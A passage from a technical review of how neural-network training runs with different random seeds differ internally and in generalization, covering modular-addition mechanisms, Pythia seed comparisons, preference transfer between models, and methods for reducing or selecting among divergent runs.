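Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They applied these programs to 100 networks trained on S₅. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing, while the one based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For about half of the networks, however, it guaranteed 0%.

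A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program's estimates may be too cautious. But when the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 did depart from their explanation. Some of these had larger weights and a higher loss than the others, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. The same training recipe had therefore produced networks with different internal structures, even though their accuracy averaged 100% when tested on every input.

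Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results were qualitatively similar. Passing those tests is therefore weak support for the coset explanation.

### The case for one shared algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock, the pizza and other known solutions all carry out one abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

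The exact method works only when p has suitable factors, and 59 has none. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a set of answers that are close together on one circle. Units with other frequencies respond to different sets, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well.

They prove that a few frequencies are enough. If a network adds up the clock scores of m randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than a share δ of its own score, with probability at least q, whenever

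m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2q)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For a 90% chance of a 10% margin, a network needs five frequencies when p = 59 and only nine when p is a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of p, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the inputs. Those used about p/2 frequencies, and the researchers can't explain why.

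The claim is still a conjecture for other groups. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles. They also treat the coset work as a refutation of the matrix account, although Wu and colleagues had found both accounts partly right.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They plotted what entered the hidden units of one frequency, for every pair of inputs, in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. Both networks produced a filled disc, as a pizza should. A clock should produce a circle, because only the sum matters.

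This is good evidence that the two networks share an early step, but it doesn't eliminate Zhong and colleagues' distinction. Their tests used the final scores, which depended heavily on a − b in pizza networks and much less in clock networks. A network could start with a disc and later remove most of the dependence on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also saw a pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a network with normal attention and then gradually fade.

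### The level of description

Whether two of these networks use the same mechanism depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

| What one compares | Result for networks that add correctly |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same for every pair |
| Overall strategy | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the inputs to the first hidden units | The same disc for the clock and the pizza, but a doughnut-like surface in simple networks that keep the two inputs separate |
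| How scores depend on a − b | Different for the clock and the pizza |
| Frequencies | Usually different for each seed |

A sufficiently vague description, such as "it adds the numbers", fits every correct network, including one that has memorized the whole table. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative because it predicts how many frequencies a network needs and rules out memorization. But it doesn't predict which frequencies a particular network uses, or which sums get low scores.

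The right level therefore depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how networks solve this kind of problem can reasonably treat the clock and the pizza as variants of one method. Editing a network, however, requires knowing which frequencies it uses, because removing frequency 16 would damage the first transformer in the table of seeds but should do little to the second.

### Do the differences affect behaviour?

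Zhong and colleagues kept only networks that got every held-out sum right, so the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers on those sums. Their scores differ, because the pizza algorithm gives the correct answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

Damage can make networks that use different algorithms give different answers. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. The clock network also made mistakes with a single circle, but its error rate didn't depend on a − b. Two networks that agree on every sum may therefore fail on different sums after someone compresses them or adds noise to their weights.

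This is weaker than the differences on HANS, where undamaged models gave different answers to unfamiliar sentences. Modular addition has no unfamiliar inputs once a network has mastered the whole table. To test whether the algorithm affects generalization, researchers could fine-tune many clock and pizza networks on a related task, such as adding three numbers, and measure their accuracy on combinations left out of training. They would need to get both kinds from the same recipe. Otherwise, the differences in attention and width that usually separate them could explain the result.

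## Comparing circuits and representations across language model runs

Nobody can write out a language model's algorithm the way researchers have for networks trained on modular addition, so comparisons between language models are less direct. Researchers compare the models' answers, the probabilities behind those answers, their activations, and what they learn from further training. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, which has ten public runs at each of five sizes.

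### Same accuracy, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested these runs on eight benchmarks and found that accuracy at each size was similar across seeds. On four of the benchmarks this means little, because all the models were guessing, which produces similar scores regardless of seed. On the other four, only two of the 50 runs, the badly trained 410M seeds 3 and 4, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

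Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's κ*, which allows for the matches that two models would get by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 if two runs always give the same answer and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. By the end of training, it was about 0.5.

This can happen when accuracy is stable. In a hypothetical example, two runs answer 80 questions with four options each. Each run picks each option equally often, so the two would agree on 25% of the questions by chance.

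| | Run B right | Run B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run A right | 30 | 10 |
| Run A wrong | 10 | 30 (same wrong answer on 20) |

Both runs have 50% accuracy. They give the same answer on 30 + 20 = 50 of the 80 questions, or 62.5%, so κ = (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. The accuracies alone don't show that the runs disagree on the other 30 questions.

Runs can agree closely without having learned the same thing. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely begun to beat chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models were all defaulting to the same wrong answers. They also compared each run only with seed 0, the original Pythia, so the figure of 0.5 would be misleading if that run were unusual.

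They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. For all seven properties they tested, probe scores were similar across seeds and rose at about the same points in training. This shows that the runs hold similar information in a similarly accessible form. Because they trained a new probe for each model, the results don't show whether the runs store that information in the same way.

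Statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, did distinguish the two poor runs. Van der Wal and colleagues used them to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Most runs went through the states in order, but the two poor runs returned to earlier states, and they departed from the usual order long before their scores fell. At 410M, the number of checkpoints in each state explained 99% of the variance in final performance. At 160M, where no run performed very poorly, it explained 3%. At the three smaller sizes, it explained between 41% and 75%, but with ten runs and four free counts, chance alone would give about 44% on average. These statistics can identify a faulty run, but there is little evidence that they explain differences between normal runs.

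### Runs can improve while growing apart

κ takes account only of a model's chosen answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities that Pythia runs give to possible next tokens. For two runs' predictions p and q in the same context, they calculated the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log[p(s)/q(s)],

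where the sum covers every token s in the vocabulary. They averaged this over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in ordinary text. The difference between runs did not simply shrink as training went on.

| Training steps | Difference between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Almost nothing; all tokens get similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
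| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use context |
| 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly in larger models | How to make better use of earlier text |

The models' loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 their predictions were getting better while becoming less alike. For example, if the next word is "pilot" and only four words are possible, two untrained runs might both give each word 25%. Later, both give "pilot" 50%, but one gives "cook" 40% and the other gives "doctor" 40%, and each gives its two remaining words 5%. Both have doubled the probability of the right word, while the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.73 (using natural logarithms).

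Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. The smallest hardly reconverged, and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. The study may underestimate the size effect at 410M, because its five seeds include the faulty seed 3, which is in four of the ten possible pairs.

Agreement between runs also varied widely by kind of word, which the averages don't show. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training less alike than they began. Function words tend to be frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the same conclusions.

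Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the turn at step 2,000 coincides with the formation of *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They suggest that these heads may stabilize training. However, the learning rate also stops rising at around this step, so the timing doesn't show whether the heads or the learning rate explains the turn. The researchers acknowledge that the learning-rate schedule may have affected the early phases.

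### The same information in different coordinates

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which has 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M. Later layers have to read information from where earlier layers wrote it in this list, but many arrangements would work equally well. In this invented example, two runs each use two numbers to record a text's sentiment and whether its subject is singular or plural.

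| Text | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, singular | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Positive, plural | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Negative, singular | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Negative, plural | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

Run 2's points are run 1's points rotated by 90 degrees. A probe trained on either run can read both properties perfectly from that run. But a probe trained on run 1 reads sentiment from the first number, where run 2 stores singular or plural, so it would classify run 2's sentiment correctly only half the time.

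The same problem affects *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Adding (2, 0) makes any negative text positive in run 1. In run 2, it turns a negative plural text, (−1, −1), into (1, −1), which is still negative but now singular. Rotated by 90 degrees to (0, 2), the vector has the intended effect in run 2.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested nine Pythia-70M seeds to see whether real runs differ in this way. The test used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" and then rebuilds the activations from them. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When McCann applied seed 1's autoencoder to other seeds, the average scores at different points in the network ranged from −2.11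 to 0.75. A single rotation at each point, fitted on one batch of text, raised them to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were about as large as random ones, with an average distance from no rotation of 31.99, compared with an expected √(2 × 512) = 32 for a random rotation.

McCann concludes that independently trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The rebuilding scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because in a smaller model McCann studied, autoencoders scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. A rotation might therefore score highly by lining up only the main directions of variation, even if the features don't match.

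A harder test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70M, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, which is still far from a perfect match.

Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, the feature directions in the middle layers matched closely across seeds without any rotation, with an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the best match among a few thousand directions should be only about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, which could explain the match.

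McCann also compared mechanisms across runs of the smaller model, a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. After aligning the runs, McCann used one run to predict how much removing each component would affect another run. The runs' outputs were almost identical, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, so the runs relied on their components to different degrees.

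For the steering test, McCann built three vectors on Pythia-70M seed 1, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other seeds. The vectors altered the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as seed 1's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was KL divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. The experiment therefore shows that an unadjusted vector can disturb another run more than the run it was built on, but not that a vector for positive sentiment makes another run negative.

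McCann recommends rotating a vector before using it on another run, but doesn't report how well rotated vectors steer these models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) offers some support. It compared different models and found that rotated vectors scored, on average, only 5.6 points lower on a measure of steering success than vectors made for the target model.

### Neurons and attention heads

Rotation can't account for every internal difference. Each neuron inside a layer applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so reordering the neurons can preserve what the network computes, but rotating them generally changes it. If two runs had the same neurons, we should be able to pair them up. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tried this with five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded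 to the same inputs. The other neurons may still carry the same information in different combinations.

Attention heads are easier to compare, because a head's attention pattern is a table of which tokens it attends to, and every run uses the same tokens. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small GPT-style designs either 5 or 50 times each. For every head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs. The middle layers were usually the least stable. In one eight-layer model, for example, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

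They also found the residual stream more stable than the heads that feed into it, which could explain why runs with different heads behave alike. But they measured the heads by direct similarity and the residual stream by CKA, which ignores rotations and which Ding and colleagues found can miss large changes. The two scores are on different scales, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The number of heads a task depends on can vary too. In ten Pythia-160M runs with 91–99% accuracy on one task, the smallest sets found to carry the answer contained one to five heads (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The price of knowing how a network computes*).

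Some evidence suggests that runs share an organization above the level of individual heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model four times with different random seeds and mapped how strongly each head affected the prediction of different kinds of token. The runs used different heads to continue repeated patterns, but kinds of token such as numbers and word endings appeared in similar places on all four maps. The researchers judged the overall similarity largely by eye, and the model had only 3 million parameters.

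### Passing a preference from one run to another

Researchers can also compare two runs by testing how one responds to data generated by the other. In their experiments on subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues trained each *student* on 10,000 number sequences from a *teacher* model fine-tuned to favour an animal. They measured how much more probability the student gave to that animal than a control student did after training on numbers from the same teacher model before its fine-tuning.

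The next table gives the share of students that ended above every control and those students' gains in percentage points. If the numbers carried no preference, the share would rarely exceed 6% in any row.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain of those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
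| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Initial weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Training text, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

Preferences passed far more strongly between copies of one pretrained model than between different runs. The medians understate this gap because they exclude students that didn't beat every control, and those were most of the students in every row except the two for copies of the same model. The shares also depend on the training settings, which Tang and colleagues varied widely.

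Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect, proved that under certain conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns from the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated data. They found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that transfer might require a shared starting point. Tang and colleagues found some transfer in every condition, including between Pythia and OLMo, so a shared starting point is not necessary. It can still help a great deal, at least when the students learn from number sequences.

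Models that share only their initial pretraining weights are much less closely related than models that share a finished pretrained model, and the effect of sharing initial weights differed between the two families. In Pythia, it raised the median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points, but in OLMo, models that shared only their initial weights did no better than models that shared neither weights nor training text.

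The Pythia results also suggest that runs differ by more than a rotation. If one run were an exact rotated copy of another, plain gradient descent would make the same changes to both, only rotated. Both would learn the same preference from the same numbers, so a drop from 35.3 points to 0.8 would be very surprising. This argument is only approximate for most of these experiments, because they used an optimizer that scales the change to each weight separately.

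However, preference transfer depends on more than internal similarity. Similarity is the same in both directions, but swapping teacher and student could substantially change the amount of transfer, even between models of the same size and architecture. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse.

The teaching method also matters. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on text that the students had written. Preferences again passed between all kinds of pairs, but copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. This richer signal seems to transfer preferences even when the models' internals don't match closely.

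Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher had begun a sequence with it. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer between copies survived, but in OLMo only 5–36% did. Much of the Pythia effect may therefore depend on whether a student's associations between particular numbers and animals match the teacher's.

### Which internal differences affect behaviour?

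The strongest evidence linking internal differences to generalization still comes from Yang and Park's experiments, where copying a representation from a good run into a poor one improved the poor run's generalization. The preference experiments show that runs also differ in what they learn from the same later training, but nobody has identified the internal property responsible. The weight statistics of the two faulty Pythia runs were associated with poor performance, but they may be a symptom of failed training rather than its cause.

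A pure rotation of a model's representations can't affect its behaviour, because its other layers compensate, but it matters when someone uses a probe, autoencoder or steering vector from one run on another.

These studies found clear differences between runs in individual neurons, attention heads and the number of heads in a circuit, but didn't link these differences to how the runs generalize. Researchers could test for a link directly in the ten Pythia-160M runs. They could check whether runs that use one head for a task fail on different unfamiliar sentences from runs that use several, then alter the heads to see whether the failures change.

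## Reducing the divergence or selecting among runs

A developer whose runs generalize differently can change the training recipe so that more of them generalize well. The developer can instead train several models, then choose one or combine them.

### Changing the training data

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested how training data affects the rule a run learns. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct, *hierarchical* rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary. Both turn "The nurse does thank the pilots who do wait" into "Does the nurse thank the pilots who do wait?" But for "The nurse who doesn't sing does laugh", the linear rule gives "Doesn't the nurse who sing does laugh?" The training questions fitted both rules, but on the stress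 test the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

The models also had to copy some statements unchanged. Some of these were *centre-embedded*, meaning that another clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Qin and colleagues varied only the copied statements and trained 50 seeds on each version. Every model got 100% on ordinary test questions. Without centre-embedded statements, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

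The outcome depended more on the seed when the copied statements were a mixture of centre-embedded and other sentences. When 10% were not centre-embedded, the runs that settled ended near either 0% or 100% on the stress test. Other runs kept switching between the rules, so stopping one slightly earlier could change the result as much as a new seed would.

Variety mattered too. Qin and colleagues counted the different sentence structures among the copied statements, all of them centre-embedded:

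| Number of structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but correct only on structures seen in training |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with large differences between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

More varied training data doesn't always favour the correct rule. When only 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, making that 1% more varied led runs to settle on the linear rule.

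These are tiny models with a 72-word vocabulary, but changing the data has also worked for BERT. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) added up to 1,215 examples to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each version. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs stayed at about 84%. When enough of the added examples used a change similar to swapping subject and object, accuracy on the HANS swaps, which had varied widely between runs, was 100%. This method requires knowing which shortcut to target, and the benefit may be narrow. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* found that models trained on HANS-like examples might still fall back on the shortcuts in other cases.

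More varied data may also reduce the spread without raising the average. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), models rehearsed generated text to avoid forgetting earlier material. The average score was about 21 whether the text was more or less varied, but the standard deviation between seeds was 2.1 with more varied text and 7.9 with less. Each figure comes from only three seeds, though, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

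### Changing the model's size

Abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models get larger. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from scoring methods that give no credit for partial progress. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*: scores from different runs at a given size can fall into two separate groups, and the share of runs in the better group changes gradually with size.

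Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | Share of successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average score rises smoothly, but no run scores near 58%. The most common score jumps from 10% to 90%, although the share of successful runs rises by the same 20 points at each step. Someone who trained one model of each size would have a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after the next smaller one had succeeded. Reporting the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs separately is therefore more informative.

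Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds. One-layer models never succeeded, however wide they were. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but the most common score jumped only in larger models. The runs still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of counting exact answers, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the split.

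They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Repeating the pretraining would have been too expensive, so they replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training from 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The split disappeared in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, which all scored around 25% or above, but the experiment mostly measured whether models relearned the answer format.

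Increasing model size can also make runs diverge. On the question task, models with three layers all scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger model applied a rule more consistently, but the rule was not always the same across runs. Even when all the relevant training sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, models trained from some seeds learned the linear one.

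### Stronger inductive biases

An *inductive bias* is a tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggested that stronger inductive biases might make BERT's behaviour on HANS more consistent, because chance would have less influence on which solution a run reaches. They also suggested training on more representative data.

The choice of architecture can build in a bias. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) compared several architectures on the question task and a task about verb forms. Only networks that processed sentences as trees consistently favoured the hierarchical rule on both.

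A bias can also come from the initial weights. In the method described in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), researchers specify which languages they consider likely, generate many examples of them, and train a network's initial weights so that it can learn each one quickly. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) found that initial weights trained on many tasks reduced, and sometimes removed, the differences between architectures. Runs that share such weights would still differ in data order.

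The main objection is that runs can agree and still be wrong. All 50 of Qin and colleagues' seeds failed when the data had no centre-embedded statements, and all 100 BERT models failed on the HANS passives. A stronger bias helps only if it favours the right rule, so a developer has to check that the runs are correct as well as consistent.

The same objection applies to training models to agree. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) adds a loss that pulls each model's predictions on unlabelled data towards the group's average. This can improve accuracy when the average is better than the individual models. But if most models have learned a shortcut, the loss would pull the others towards it.

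### Training models to disagree

If several rules fit the labelled data, a developer can instead try to find a model for each rule and then choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with DivDis, a method that trains one network with several heads, each giving its own answers. The heads must all fit the labelled data, but their answers on unlabelled data from the new source should be unrelated. The loss adds up three terms, over all heads i and all pairs of heads i and j:

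Σ labelled loss(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i).

- I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer tells you about the other's.
- R(i) penalizes a head if the overall shares of its answers are far from those expected, for instance if it gives every input the same label.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of these two terms.

In the stars and moons example, suppose the unlabelled pictures show each shape equally often in each location. A head that uses shape and one that uses location would then agree half the time, and their mutual information would be 0. If both used shape, it would be 0.69 (using natural logarithms). It would also be 0.69 if the heads always gave opposite answers, since both would still depend on the same cue, which is why the method doesn't simply reward disagreement.

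A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the most correct answers is selected. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method, with two models or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
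|---|---|
| Averaging two ordinary runs | 34.8% |
| Choosing between two ordinary runs | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between ordinary runs hardly helped, presumably because both runs relied on the background. DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%. Another method reached 81%, but only when the researchers tuned its settings using group labels.

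Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model normally. With two classes, the loss for the second model is

labelled loss + α × average of −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to class 1 on an unlabelled input, and α is a weight. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each picks its answer at random with these probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, it is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives class 1 only 0.1, it is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic also learns to disagree with an existing network, but they use it to estimate error, whereas here the second model may be the better one.

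The next table gives the accuracy of the better of two models. In the first two tasks, each picture shows a digit beside another object, and during training either one is enough to predict the label. The test requires the model to use the object.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test source | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress, beside a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
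| Car or truck, beside a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour detection in a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the gain was less than a point. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that D-BAT can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second model can learn to recognize them and change its answer only on those inputs.

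*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that D-BAT and DivDis both depend heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the shortcut is always wrong on that data, because the second model is then right whenever it disagrees with the shortcut. DivDis works best when the shortcut is right half the time. When these conditions weren't met, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training up to five models instead of two didn't make up for this.

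Disagreement alone leaves too many possible labellings. With two classes, 20 unlabelled inputs can be labelled in over a million ways, and a flexible network could fit the training data and produce any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that in a large set of models, any two can disagree on at least half of the inputs while none beats chance. These methods therefore also need an inductive bias that makes the right rule one of the first the network finds.

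### Choosing a run by stress test

Choosing a run works only if the runs really differ and at least one of them is good. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the advantage that we can expect a chosen run to keep on new examples of the same kind is

observed advantage × (true variance between runs / total variance).

For the BERT models on subject-object swaps, this ratio is about 0.99, so the best run should keep nearly all its advantage on new test data. For long training on CIFAR-10 it is only about 0.05, which is why *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that high-scoring seeds did not keep their advantage.

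The highest score among several runs is also too optimistic an estimate of that run's accuracy. Suppose that 50 runs all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer tests them on 100 examples. The best run will typically score about 89%, but it should score about 80% on new examples. The developer therefore needs separate examples to measure the chosen run's accuracy.

The stress test also has to resemble the intended use, since a run that does well on one stress test may do badly on another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing a model for a new source of data: testing on held-out data from the training sources, leaving out one training source at a time and testing on it, or using labelled data from the new source. The last option gives the most relevant information, but the new source is then no longer a fair test of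 how well the method handles unfamiliar data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites the earlier paper's finding that most of the gains reported on a set of coloured digits vanished when researchers didn't use the test source for selection. In its own experiments, it sets aside an additional source only for choosing models.

The score used to select a model can matter as much as the training method. Lee, Yao and Finn cite figures for JTT, a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Its worst-group accuracy on bird photographs was 86.7% when researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy.

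It is also best to choose the seed after tuning, because tuning can change how the seeds rank. When Dufour and colleagues tuned how strongly their 25 image generators followed the requested category, the spread between seeds halved, but eight seeds moved at least five places in the ranking.

### Averaging several runs

Kim and colleagues trained language models on a fixed amount of text and estimated the lowest loss they could reach by enlarging one model or by averaging more 300-million-parameter models. The estimates were 3.43 for enlarging and 3.34 for averaging. Because running many models takes a lot of compute, they also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an average of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

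These gains are on familiar data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data depends mostly on its accuracy on familiar data, and that a single larger network can match the ensemble's performance. Averaging therefore seems to give no special advantage on unfamiliar data.

With a majority vote, we can work out when combining runs helps. For two possible answers, *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) gives the formula

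vote error = average error − D_good + D_bad.

D_good is the share of individual answers that differ from the majority when the majority is right, and D_bad is the share that differ when it is wrong. Suppose five models answer two questions. Four are right on the first and two on the second, so the average error is 40%. One of the ten answers is a mistake that the majority vote corrects (D_good = 10%), and two are correct answers that it overrules (D_bad = 20%). The vote's error is 40 − 10 + 20 = 50%, which is higher than the average error.

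On HANS, a majority vote could easily do worse than the best single model. If 19% of the BERT models got each subject-object swap right, the vote would get every swap wrong, although the best single model gets 66% right. Voting makes the result more predictable, but it favours whichever rule is more common. If 60% of runs learn the right rule and the rest all learn the same wrong one, a vote among 25 runs will follow the right rule about 85% of the time. If only 40% learn the right rule, the vote will follow it about 15% of the time.

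Using a few labels to give better runs more weight can improve an ensemble. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives each member a weight proportional to e^(−number of mistakes) on a small labelled set. Three members with 0, 1 and 3 mistakes would get weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%. The paper tests this on models that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Reweighting raised the ensemble's accuracy at judging which answer was less harmful from 50.9% with equal weights to 57.7%. Fine-tuning a model on such judgements gave 73.3%, so reweighting achieved only part of the possible gain.

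Weighting the members of an ensemble differently cannot correct examples that all of them get wrong. On MNLI, such examples would give any vote among the 100 BERT models an error of at least 5.4%.

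## Judging an interpretability claim made from one model

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes describing an individual model from generalizing to a population of models. A researcher who finds a circuit in one language model can describe it without claiming that other models have it. To generalize, the researcher has to treat the model as a sample and say which population it comes from and why it is likely to be typical.

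A claim based on a circuit in Pythia-160M could be about runs of the same recipe, Pythia models of all sizes, or transformers trained on English text in general. The circuit is a sample of one from each of these populations. The smallest population, runs of the same recipe, is the easiest to defend because its members differ only by chance.

A description of one model is sometimes enough. For example, someone who wants to fix a fault in a widely used model needs to know how that model works, regardless of how other training runs would have turned out. Trott argues that most interpretability research aims to do more than describe a single model, and considers the objection that automated searches could find the circuits in each new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits resemble one another. A more practical problem is that automated searches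 can return quite different circuits for the same model.

### What it means for two models to have the same circuit

Researchers usually name an attention head by its layer and its number within the layer, so head 5.1 is head 1 in layer 5. The second number is arbitrary because the heads in a layer run in parallel and could be in any order. "The same circuit" in two models therefore can't be defined by matching head numbers. Trott lists five senses in which circuits in two models might correspond. The examples below concern a head that attends to the previous token.

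| Sense | What the circuits share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have a head that attends to the previous token |
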